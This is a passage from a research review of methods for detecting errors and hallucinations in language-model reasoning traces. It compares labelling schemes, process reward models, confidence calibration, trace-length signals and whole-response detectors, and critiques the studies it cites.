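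None of the definitions covers suppositions. "If it opened in 1903, the answer would be 24 years" is true, but a fact-checker that splits the trace into separate claims could extract "Parliament opened in 1903" and mark it false. Mathematical traces are full of such assumptions, so the wording of the annotator's instructions may matter a lot for them.

None of the labels, under any of the rules, show that the model dropped a true claim. If the model had written "No, it met somewhere else", an annotator could mark that denial as false, but merely dropping a true claim isn't an error. A detector could therefore score perfectly on any of these labels without detecting when a model abandons a correct claim.

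The rules differ most when errors cancel out. In the last sentence, the model gets the right number from two wrong dates. Under error propagation, that sentence is wrong because it builds on mistakes. Under the prefix rule, however, the reasoning must count as clean by that point, because Lu, Pan and colleagues require the last prefix label to match the answer.

### How the streaming dataset labels recovery

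That requirement comes from how the dataset was built. Its questions come from existing sets of multi-hop and logic problems, and its traces come from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the DeepSeek distill. Only the DeepSeek distill is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged whether each final answer matched the answer key in meaning. With that verdict in its prompt, it then labelled every sentence in the trace. If the answer was wrong, it had to find the turning point and label the trace as corrupted at its end. If the answer was right, it had to check whether the reasoning had returned to a correct path.

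| | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 73.47% | 66.63% | 48.33% |
| Wrong steps | 38.80% | 36.04% | 13.74% |
| Corrupted prefixes | 58.96% | 50.73% | 27.64% |
| Average steps per trace | 23.32 | 18.20 | 32.02 |
| Traces before filtering | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Traces after filtering | about 2,500 | about 2,900 | about 2,800 |

An average DeepSeek trace has 4.4 wrong sentences, but the prefix is labeled corrupted at 8.9 sentences. So on average, at least four sentences per trace are acceptable in themselves but appear while an earlier error still affects the prefix label. A detector that flags these sentences agrees with the prefix labels but raises false alarms under the step labels.

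Lu, Pan and colleagues then removed traces with implausible labels. Some had a "severe logical epiphany", in which the prefix label changes from corrupted to clean at a sentence that is itself labelled wrong, usually after five or more corrupted sentences in a row. Others had the reverse pattern, in which a long clean stretch becomes corrupted at a sentence with no error. The team also removed any trace whose last prefix label didn't match its answer.

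The totals in the table imply losses of roughly 900 Llama traces, 100 Qwen traces and 700 DeepSeek traces, but Lu, Pan and colleagues don't break these down by cause, so the number removed by the epiphany filter is unknown. Ordinary self-corrections pass the filter because the sentence that makes the correction is labelled correct. The filter could still remove a genuine self-correction if it came after a long corrupted stretch and the correcting sentence contained a new mistake, as in "No, it opened in 1901, in Sydney". It probably removes few of these, though that is a guess from the filter's definition.

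Human experts checked 5% of the filtered data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels they reviewed. They also checked whether apparent recoveries involved a real correction. The paper reports no separate agreement rate for that check, although its two worked examples suggest it should.

In the first example, the model has to say when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies Descartes, then spends seven sentences on whether he was born in France or the Netherlands, inventing a place called "Herveyn". Then it turns to his dates and answers correctly. Lu, Pan and colleagues call this self-correction, and the prefix label returns to clean as soon as the model starts on the dates. But the model never takes back the invented place. "Clean" here seems to mean that the error no longer affects the answer, not that the model has withdrawn it. Even the sentence in which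 the model correctly settles on France is labeled wrong.

The second example is a puzzle about the finishing order of five golfers. The model answers that Mya finished second-to-last, which is correct because it is one of the premises, but the answer key wrongly puts Dan in that position. Many of the step labels are fair, since the trace repeatedly contradicts itself in its second half. However, the last prefix had to be labelled corrupted because the answer didn't match the key. With a correct key, the same text would have needed a clean final label. An earlier sentence, in which the model wrongly calls two compatible premises inconsistent, is labelled clean on both counts, although the paper's commentary describes it as a critical error.

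One bad answer key shows how an answer-aware procedure can carry a mistake in the key back into the labels for the reasoning, though it doesn't show that such mistakes are common. This example also means that a detector trained on prefix labels is learning partly to predict the marked answer.

### Process reward models and self-corrected steps

Most work on errors in individual steps comes from research on process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or to train another model. According to Yang and colleagues, the usual training data include every step of a correct solution but stop at the first error in an incorrect one. A PRM trained this way has few examples of a model making an error and then recovering.

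Some developers avoid human labels by estimating each step's chance of leading to the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, an open PRM, as trained this way. In Yang and colleagues' version of the method, a model continues the solution several times from a step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. But a model that can correct itself may reach the right answer from a false step, which is then labeled correct. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues used two different models, the labels matched for only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

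One test of whether self-correction confuses existing process reward models (PRMs) used two sets of mathematical solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model made errors and then corrected them. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM correctly judged to be right.

| PRM | No errors | Errors, then self-correction |
|---|---|---|
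| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Math-Shepherd rejected nearly three-quarters of the solutions that had recovered from an error. Part of the difference may come from length or difficulty, since self-corrected solutions are probably longer and answer harder questions. Because neither set contains a wrong answer, a PRM that approved everything would score 100% on both. The figures are also for whole solutions, so they don't measure how often a PRM flagged the step that the model later repaired. Flagging that step would be right under every rule except the final-answer one. The low figures do show that PRMs often penalize the whole solution for an error that was later repaired.

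A second test checked each step of 800 solutions against labels from OpenAI's o1 and human annotators. Math-Shepherd accepted only 38% of the correct steps and Skywork only 35%. The Qwen PRM accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. The PRM that Yang and colleagues trained with their own rules was more balanced. It accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 15% of the steps it accepted were wrong. But it had an advantage, because the test appears to use the same labelling rules as its training data.

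In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built the DeltaBench benchmark from 1,236 traces by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The questions cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and GPT-4 divided each trace into about 16 sections. Human annotators with postgraduate degrees marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether it contained a reflection that worked. They judged about 68% of the reflections useless. A detector has to find every section with an error, not only the first.

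The best performer was GPT-4-turbo-128k, which read the whole trace as a critic. On average it found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found 30%, and 35% of its flags were correct. It found so few partly because He and colleagues flagged only sections whose score fell more than one standard deviation below the average, which would be about one section in six if the scores followed a bell curve. The PRM does better on a measure without this cut-off. In 49% of traces, the section it scored lowest contained an error.

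Critics got worse as traces got longer, while process reward models were steadier but weaker overall. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at critiquing its own traces than those of other models. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the absolute figures probably understate what current critics can do.

DeltaBench's labels make it possible to compare errors that the model later repairs with errors that persist. However, its headline scores combine the two, so a critic that caught only harmless, repaired errors could get the same score as one that caught only the errors behind wrong answers. Neither these scores nor the results from Yang and colleagues show how often critics or PRMs flag repaired steps.

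### Is the first error enough?

First-error labels have practical advantages. An annotator can stop reading at the first mistake, and scoring a detector only requires checking whether it picked the same step. Annotators also have less to disagree about. In both the kept-consequence case and the cancelling-errors case, the first error is plainly sentence 1, whereas labelling the later sentences means working out which claims depend on which, which is hard for weaker annotators. When Yang and colleagues had people check step labels that models made under their rules, o1's labels were right 96% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 73% and GPT-4o's 67%. Paying people to label every section is also expensive, at about $15 per trace for DeltaBench.

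For short solutions without self-correction, stopping at the first error loses little, because the steps after a mistake usually build on it. In long traces, it can discard most of the text. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by training one PRM on full traces and another on the same traces cut off at the first error. Each PRM then chose the best of 64 solutions to every problem. On MATH500, accuracy was 79.2% with the full labels and 78.0% with the cut-off labels. The difference disappeared when they added more cut-off traces to match the number of labelled steps. On AIME 2024, the full labels still did better, at 23.3% against 16.7%, but that set has only 30 problems, so the difference is seven right answers instead of five.

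For choosing answers, labels beyond the first error help mainly by providing more training data per trace, and there is little evidence that they work better than the same number of first-error labels. Claim tracking differs because a detector must also detect when the model withdraws a false claim. First-error labels stop before that happens, so a detector that never cleared an alarm could get a perfect score on them.

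## Metacognition: doubt in the text and confidence in the model

Metacognition is a term from psychology. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which tracks how the task is going. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta level, such as a student's sense that she hasn't learned a word yet. *Control* is the influence of the meta level on the task, as when that sense makes her keep studying the word. Either can fail without the other. For example, control fails when a student knows she hasn't learned the word but closes the book anyway.

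In a language model, monitoring would require a signal that separates the claims the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Control would require that signal to affect what the model does next, for instance by making the model check a claim, drop the claim or decline to answer. In the Canberra trace, "Wait, was it Sydney?" looks like monitoring and "Drop it" looks like control. But a model that has learned from many texts in which "wait" comes before a correction could write both sentences without such a signal. To establish monitoring, researchers have to check the signal against the truth of many claims. To establish control, they have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

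### Four things people call confidence

Suppose a model writes "Maybe Parliament sat in Sydney" and then, when a user asks, states 90% confidence in that claim. The doubt expressed by "maybe" and the stated confidence are both in the text. Suppose also that the model gave the token "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, and that a probe on its hidden states estimates the chance of an error at 0.8. All four could occur together because each comes from a different measurement.

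A token's probability measures only how likely the model is to write that token next, and its meaning changes when a long trace comes before the answer. If the trace has just concluded "So the answer is Canberra", the model will almost certainly write "Canberra" next, however weak the reasoning was. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied this by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Althoubi predicted correctness from a weighted sum of six signals, one of which was the answer's log-probability. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer counted as evidence of error. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes. These weights don't show how log-probability would do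 alone, because a signal that predicts correctness on its own can still get a negative weight when combined with others that overlap with it. They are still a reason not to assume that a rule tuned on finished responses will work after a trace.

Token probabilities within the trace can also be informative. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) defines token confidence as the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80, so the score is higher when one candidate dominates. Averaging the score over a trace helps separate right from wrong reasoning, but it can hide a stretch of low confidence where the mistake happened. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) therefore follows uncertainty through the trace. On grade-school maths problems, average entropy fell in both right and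 wrong traces, and they differed clearly only in some sections.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Stated confidence *discriminates* if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

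Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that a model with 70% accuracy can get a perfect ECE by stating 70% confidence every time. The table compares this model with an invented one that also gets seven of ten questions right, but states 95% confidence for its right answers and 85% for its wrong ones.

| | Always 70% | 95% if right, 85% if wrong |
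|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 points | 29 points |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 50% | 100% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The second model is badly overconfident, and a user who trusted its answers at 85% confidence would be wrong every time. A detector that flags every answer below 90% would catch all its errors, but finding that cut-off requires examples with known answers.

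Real models sometimes behave like this. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that non-reasoning models on multiple-choice tests tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it wasn't. On one set of maths questions, this helped the non-reasoning GLM-4 reach an AUROC of 68.1%, compared with 63.3% for its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, which had the better Brier score. The missing option was a clue that the model had made an error, but a model answering open questions wouldn't have that clue.

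### The confidence equation

In Lu and colleagues' equation for reflection, the change in confidence when the model revisits a claim is a weighted sum of feedback from the reasoning (f) and the pull of the prompt (g). They assume that g increases with the similarity in meaning between the claim and the prompt. They infer that the expected change in confidence is positive when the revisited claim is closer to the prompt than the earlier one was, but this doesn't follow from the equation. Suppose f and g each have a weight of 0.5, f is −0.4, and greater similarity raises g from 0.1 to 0.3. Confidence then falls by 0.05 instead of 0.15. A closer match makes a rise more likely, but the outcome also depends on the feedback.

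Since the audit didn't measure confidence, Lu and colleagues infer it from wording. For RFC 3866, they describe the model's confidence as declining when it moves from statements to questions. They also treat the short final answers to Type I questions (211 tokens on average, against 621 in the control) as overconfident, but a short answer to a question like "When was this published?" is weak evidence of confidence.

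That weakens the claim that hallucinations come from a metacognitive failure, because at least three different problems could produce the same text. The model may lack the fact, it may have no signal that its claim is doubtful, or it may have the signal but not use it. Only the last two are failures of metacognition. The checksum case looks like a failure of control, since the trace contains the right objection but the model overrides it with further argument. The RFC 3866 case looks more like a failure of monitoring, since none of the doubts in the trace are about the false title. However, the text doesn't show what signals the model had in either case.

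The choice of questions is also a problem, because the Type I filter kept only consistent answers and so favours errors on which the model doesn't waver. Even a model whose doubts were usually well placed would make some errors like these. To find out how often monitoring fails, researchers would need to score the model's confidence on every question, including those it gets right, and check how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

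### Does longer reasoning improve stated confidence?

Yoon and colleagues collected the kind of scores the audit lacks. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families on six sets of questions. Each model answered and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure.

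The improvement varied in size and kind. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 4.2 points, compared with 12.9 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 78.2% against 76.9%. GLM-Z1 improved on GLM-4 on both measures, with an AUROC of 77.7% against 67.5%. All the reasoning models still rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

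To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at each tenth of their length and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the trace went on, but the non-reasoning models' scores did not. In one trace, the model answers "Cleisthenes", an Athenian reformer, at every cut. Its stated confidence rises when it recalls that he created the council of 500, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects Pericles. Researchers could use the same method to measure the confidence changes that Lu and colleagues inferred.

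Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the traces and had the DeepSeek distill state its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 edited the traces for two of the conditions. In one it removed the words of doubt, and in the other it removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
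|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 4.2 | 78.2% | 49.1% | 19.5 | 74.9% |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 | 76.3% | 49.4% | 18.7 | 71.8% |
| Without words of doubt | 72.6% | 10.9 | 83.7% | 50.0% | 26.2 | 78.4% |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 73.4% | 50.0% | 34.1 | 72.8% |
| No trace | 69.7% | 15.0 | 68.9% | 45.7% | 35.9 | 61.8% |

Removing the words of doubt made the model more overconfident but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were mostly right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to its use of only two levels. But using two levels doesn't raise AUROC unless the model also gives the right answers the higher one. Another explanation is that "maybe" and "I think" lowered the stated confidence for right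 and wrong answers alike, which improved calibration but made them harder to tell apart.

Removing the alternatives and backtracking made both measures worse, which suggests that revision informs the model's stated confidence. However, the edited trace is also shorter and gives only the case for the answer, and one-sided evidence alone may make a model sound surer. Testing a trace that keeps the evidence against the answer without the backtracking would help separate the effect of revision from the effect of one-sided evidence.

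When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a trace to force more reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve. Showing non-reasoning models three examples of slower, self-questioning reasoning worked better. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points and its AUROC rose from 63.1% to 79.6%, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

There is also evidence that reasoning can make a model's confidence less reliable. Althoubi cites a study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning made reasoning models more overconfident, and one by Fu and colleagues in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. In a training experiment by Devic and colleagues, 200 steps of reinforcement learning on maths lowered the average AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence from 61.8% to between 55.9% and 56.9%, depending on the training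 method. So training a model to reason doesn't automatically produce the advantage that Yoon and colleagues found, and the training method seems to matter.

### Trace length as a signal

If a model reasons longer on questions it finds hard, trace length might indicate its uncertainty without anyone having to ask how confident it is. Devic and colleagues tested this on six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 and ten sets of questions. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence. The two signals overlapped only partly, so combining them helped. Adding them on a common scale, with longer traces counted as less certain, gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

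Question difficulty might explain the whole effect, since harder questions need more steps and also produce more errors. To check this, Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 maths questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and length still predicted errors within each group. But a question that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for the model being tested. *ShorterBetter* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing ten responses to the same question. For two small DeepSeek distills, wrong responses were on average 5,541 and 5,910 tokens longer than right ones. Difficulty can't explain those gaps, although traces that repeated themselves without finishing could account for part of them.

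Trace length is a less dependable signal for a single trace. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), by contrast, most models did slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. Perhaps a longer trace helps when the task is to find many relationships in a document rather than one answer.

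Researchers also disagree about where the signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor signal in their base models and concluded that reasoning training makes it useful. But in Althoubi's tests on the MATH-500 problems, length had an average AUROC of 87.2% for reasoning models and 87.8% for non-reasoning ones. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question, because length varies much more in open-ended maths than in multiple choice. If that is right, reasoning training can strengthen the signal but isn't necessary for it. For all eight models, length's AUROC was 8 to 22 points lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500.

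Words of doubt are closely tied to trace length. Devic and colleagues counted "forking tokens", such as "maybe" and "wait", which appear where the model's next-token probabilities are usually spread out. For OpenThinker2-32B, one of the reasoning models they tested, the average AUROC was 72.8% for length, 73.8% for the count of forking tokens and 73.9% for both together. Adding the count to length improved AUROC by about one point.

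Althoubi found even less. Counting hedging expressions gave an AUROC of 80.7% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. When Althoubi scored only the difference between the actual count and the count predicted from the response's length, the AUROC fell to 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing. In this test, the count added nothing for a detector that already had the length. Doubt could still be relevant, since it may be what made the responses long.

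Other tasks give a more mixed result. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts, adjusting for length, model and question. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than right ones. The other task showed no clear difference in hedging. On both tasks, the density of self-corrections had no statistically significant relationship with correctness. This directly tests the third sense of "capture", the use of revision as evidence, and the amount of self-correction fails that test on these tasks. *What* a model corrects could still be informative, because density counts every correction the same way.

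### Does the text record what drives the answer?

A trace is *faithful* to the process if it reflects what determined the answer. Yu and colleagues stress that a match between the trace and the answer can't establish this, because a model could write a coherent explanation after reaching the answer another way. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

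Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the traces in the table above barely changed accuracy, which went from 72.7% to 73.1% on TriviaQA and from 49.1% to 50.0% on NonambigQA. Even with no trace, accuracy fell by only about three points. On these factual questions, much of the visible checking had little effect on the answer, although it did affect the stated confidence. Because GPT-4.1 kept exactly the parts that supported the original answer, the test can show that the model didn't need the checking passages to stay with its answer, but not that they played no part in choosing it. Checking seems to matter somewhat more in maths, where Kang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered accuracy by almost four points.

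Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach and added corrections. They chose 40 hallucinated traces and had OpenAI's o3 model find the first false claim in each, keeping only the cases where o3 gave the same result five times. Then o3 wrote a correction in the style of the trace, with phrases like "Hmm". In separate copies of the trace, the researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the first false claim. They cut off the rest of the trace and had a 14-billion-parameter distill of DeepSeek-R1 continue from there. They also planted a false statement in 30 traces that had led to correct answers. Two experts independently reviewed the resulting 150 samples, and a third resolved any remaining disagreements.

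The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome (27 of 120, if the percentage covers all the corrected copies). Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones. Lu and colleagues call the model's resistance to correction "chain disloyalty" and argue that it couldn't properly use a correction that hadn't come from its own knowledge.

There are simpler explanations for much of the gap. A typical Type I trace contains nearly seven false claims, and the researchers corrected only the first. In one of their examples, the model accepts the correction and drops a later false claim because of it, but another error still reaches the answer. The researchers also counted a hallucination as persisting if any factual error remained. Repeating the correction in later reasoning could be enough to count as accepting it, even though a model can repeat a sentence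 without relying on it.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but a much smaller model finished them, and it may have lacked facts that the larger one had. The procedure also has no control run in which the smaller model continues from the same points without a correction. Some answers might have improved anyway, and others might have got worse because the smaller model took over, so we can't tell from the 22.5% how much the corrections themselves achieved.

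The planted errors have varied effects. In one example, the false statement carries through to the answer. In another, the model accepts it for a few steps and then drops it. In a third, the model rejects it at once and still answers correctly. The text of a trace can clearly influence the answer, as Feng and colleagues also found when they deleted failed branches. But the answer may not depend on a claim in the trace, even if the model appears to accept it.

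### What a detector can learn about confidence from text alone

A detector that reads only the text can use its words of doubt, its length and any stated confidence. It can learn how these relate to errors for a particular model and kind of question. This can be useful, since length and stated confidence reach AUROCs of 70% to 80% on factual questions.

A text-only detector has no access to the probabilities a model assigned to its words. Suppose two models both write "No, it was Melbourne", but one gave "Melbourne" a probability of 0.95 and the other gave it 0.50. The detector has to score these identical sentences the same. A single trace can't reveal the difference, but drawing more samples from each model would.

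Training can also change the text without a matching change in the answers. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that penalizing long traces during training can remove cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy. A detector that has learned to rate long, hesitant traces as risky might then rate the new model as safer, even if the model made just as many mistakes.

Checking whether the text matches the model's confidence also requires choosing how to measure that confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence expressed in traces with three estimates of the model's confidence, including agreement among samples and a measure based on token probabilities. The same trace could look faithful by one estimate and unfaithful by another. Agreement among samples usually gave lower and more scattered results, and the choice of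 estimate affected the results more than the length of the trace did. A text-only detector could therefore match one estimate closely and still miss what the others measure.

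## Detectors that score the response as a whole

The audit of RFC traces is the most direct test of existing detectors on reasoning traces. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods that were designed for ordinary responses and don't use an outside knowledge base, and they report accuracy and recall at a cut-off chosen on separate validation data. Each method gave every response a single score.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | AUROC | Running time |
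|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 53.24% | 83.75% | 53.14% ± 5.39 | minutes |
| Self-attention | 54.13% | 62.35% | 45.87% ± 7.13 | minutes |
| Hidden-state spread | 61.59% | 91.77% | 50.14% ± 4.76 | minutes |
| HDM2 | 36.67% | 32.85% | 45.47% ± 1.15 | minutes |
| CCP | 43.18% | 10.00% | 41.24% ± 0.94 | hours |
| SelfCheckGPT | 54.67% | 76.67% | 71.43% ± 1.22 | hours |
| Semantic entropy | 78.95% | 81.82% | 85.23% ± 0.55 | days |

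The first three detectors did no better than guessing, and HDM2 and CCP did worse. According to the paper's introduction, "alternative detection methods yielded AUROC scores below 55%", which is true of these five but not of SelfCheckGPT. For semantic entropy, the introduction gives only the accuracy, 78.95%, which sounds weaker than an AUROC of 85.23%.

Recall alone makes some of the detectors look better than they are. The hidden-state method caught 92% of the hallucinated responses, but its accuracy and F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) imply that it also flagged about 69% of the sound ones. SelfCheckGPT ranks responses fairly well, but at the chosen cut-off it flagged roughly 61% of the sound responses, so its accuracy was barely above that of token entropy. A higher cut-off might have improved its accuracy.

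The same arithmetic gives a different share of hallucinated responses for each detector, from about 26% for HDM2 to 58% for semantic entropy. Either the detectors didn't all run on the same responses, or the figures are averages over several runs or groups, in which case the arithmetic is only rough.

Lu and colleagues don't report how many responses they tested. The results for semantic entropy exactly match a sample of 19, with 15 responses classified correctly, 9 of 11 hallucinated ones caught, and 75 of 88 pairs ranked in the right order. A larger sample could produce the same percentages, and the reported spread of 0.67 points in accuracy fits poorly with 19 responses, since each one would change accuracy by more than five points. But a small sample would be consistent with the running time, which could reach two hours for a single input of 1,014 tokens. At that speed, 19 responses would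 take up to 38 hours, while one response to each of the 1,515 questions could take four months. If the sample was 19, the AUROC would have a standard error of about nine points.

### Whose uncertainty did the detectors measure?

DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses in the dataset, but Lu and colleagues ran the detectors on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For the hidden-state method, they used teacher forcing, feeding the existing responses to the smaller model and recording its hidden states at each token. So the detectors that use internal signals apparently measured how the smaller model processes text that another model wrote.

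This could produce errors that have nothing to do with reflection. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 correctly states an obscure fact about RFC 3866 that the smaller model lacks. The smaller model may give those words a low probability, so the detector counts a true claim as doubtful. A false but plausible claim could get a high probability from both models. The near-chance results may therefore mean that one model's internal signals are a poor guide to another model's errors. Having the 14-billion-parameter model write the responses too would have ruled out this explanation.

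### Why uncertainty can fall while an error remains

Lu and colleagues also looked at how CCP changes during a response. Higher values mean more uncertainty, and the last column is the average of the two halves.

| Group | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.352 | 0.295 | 0.324 |
| Type I control | 0.329 | 0.315 | 0.322 |
| Type II | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.293 |
| Type II control | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.272 |

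Uncertainty falls in all four groups. One likely reason is that later text repeats earlier text. When a model first writes that Parliament moved to Canberra in 1913, several other years may be almost as probable. Once "1913" is in the trace, the model can copy it. If the claim's token confidence is 0.56 the first time and 0.98 in each of nine repetitions, the average is 0.94, even though the model has found no new evidence for the claim. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the model confidently builds on a flawed premise.

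But uncertainty also falls in the control groups, where the final answers are right, so a fall doesn't by itself indicate an error. The averages for Type I and its control are almost identical, which helps explain why a detector that averages CCP over the whole response can't distinguish them.

The evidence that the model is most uncertain at the start is weaker. Lu and colleagues also split the responses at one-third and two-thirds, and their values for the last two-thirds are identical to those for the last third in every group, which looks like a copying error. If the values for the last third are correct and the thirds are equal in length, uncertainty peaks in the middle third in three of the four groups. For Type I, it would rise from 0.308 to 0.458 and then fall to 0.268. Only the low value at the end is common to all four groups. The middle of a trace may well be where the model tries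 out and abandons candidates, but the CCP analysis doesn't link the values to particular claims.

Semantic entropy can fall for a related reason. Lu and colleagues found that some hallucinated traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones, and attribute this to the model repeatedly trying to correct the same false claim. Suppose a trace contains four claims with an entropy of 0.9 each and one false claim with an entropy of 0.2, because the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer when asked about it. The average is 0.76. If the model restates the false claim five more times while trying to correct it, the average over all ten claims falls to 0.48, and the trace looks more reliable than before.

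This would be a serious flaw in any detector meant to use revision as evidence, since repeated failed corrections ought to raise the risk score. But Lu and colleagues say only that it happens "in certain cases" and give no count. It can't have dominated their test, because semantic entropy did better there than every other method.

They also compared SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and CCP on individual claims, using one response from each of the four groups. They picked out the claims that all three detectors scored similarly and checked them by hand. All three gave high risk scores to some true claims and low ones to some false claims. The main text and the figure captions are inconsistent about which examples show which kind of error, and the paper gives no count of errors over a larger set.

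The three methods could plausibly share errors, because they all depend on what a model is likely to write. If it strongly associates RFC 3866 with email, it will give the false title a high probability and repeat it across samples, so combining the three scores wouldn't help. Lu and colleagues suggest that good results on long texts may come from errors on individual claims cancelling out. That would explain how a detector could rank whole responses well but score individual claims unreliably, though four examples are too few to establish it.

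### Do low scores mean that detectors miss reflection?

The test isn't specific enough to show that detectors don't capture reflection and metacognition, although Lu and colleagues read the low scores that way. Its labels apply to whole responses, so it didn't score detectors on whether they noticed that a claim had been withdrawn. Even the comparison of individual claims checked only whether they were true, not whether they had been withdrawn.

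A low AUROC could have other causes, such as the mismatch between the Type I recall questions and the "why" questions of the controls. For example, CCP may assign lower confidence to a sound explanation that could be worded many ways than to a wrong date. To show that reflection was the cause, the researchers would have to compare responses to similar questions that contain different amounts of reflection. They used GPT-4o-mini to count the reflections in the traces, but they don't report whether the detectors did worse on traces with higher counts.

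The closest result to a test of robustness to revision comes from the Type II control, whose answers correct all three planted errors. Lu and colleagues report that the methods based on semantic consistency were 49.04% accurate on this group. Every answer in it is sound, so these methods wrongly flagged about half of them. The false statements that the traces mention and reject may have caused this, but the paper doesn't compare flagged and unflagged traces to check.

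Accuracy on Type I was 42.86%, so the methods missed more than half of these hallucinations. The paper's explanations for this result and the Type II control result seem to be swapped. The Type I result is attributed to correct answers mistaken for hallucinations, though that group has only wrong answers. The explanation for the Type II control result is missed false claims, but all the claims in that group are true. Switching the explanations gives a reasonable account, because these methods look for disagreement and can miss answers that are consistently wrong, as the Type I answers are.

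Lu and colleagues also say that the detectors perform well on ordinary long texts but poorly on reasoning traces. Their experiment included no ordinary texts, so it can't show that the detectors do worse on traces. Testing this would require running the same detectors on the same questions with and without reasoning.

### What step-by-step reasoning does to the scores

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, using three instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and one from Mistral, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each model answered directly and then with three prompts for intermediate steps. The simplest is an instruction to think step by step, and another is an instruction to identify the subproblems first.

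The first experiments used multiple-choice questions, where the detector is just the probability of the chosen option. The table compares direct answers with answers given after the step-by-step prompt.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
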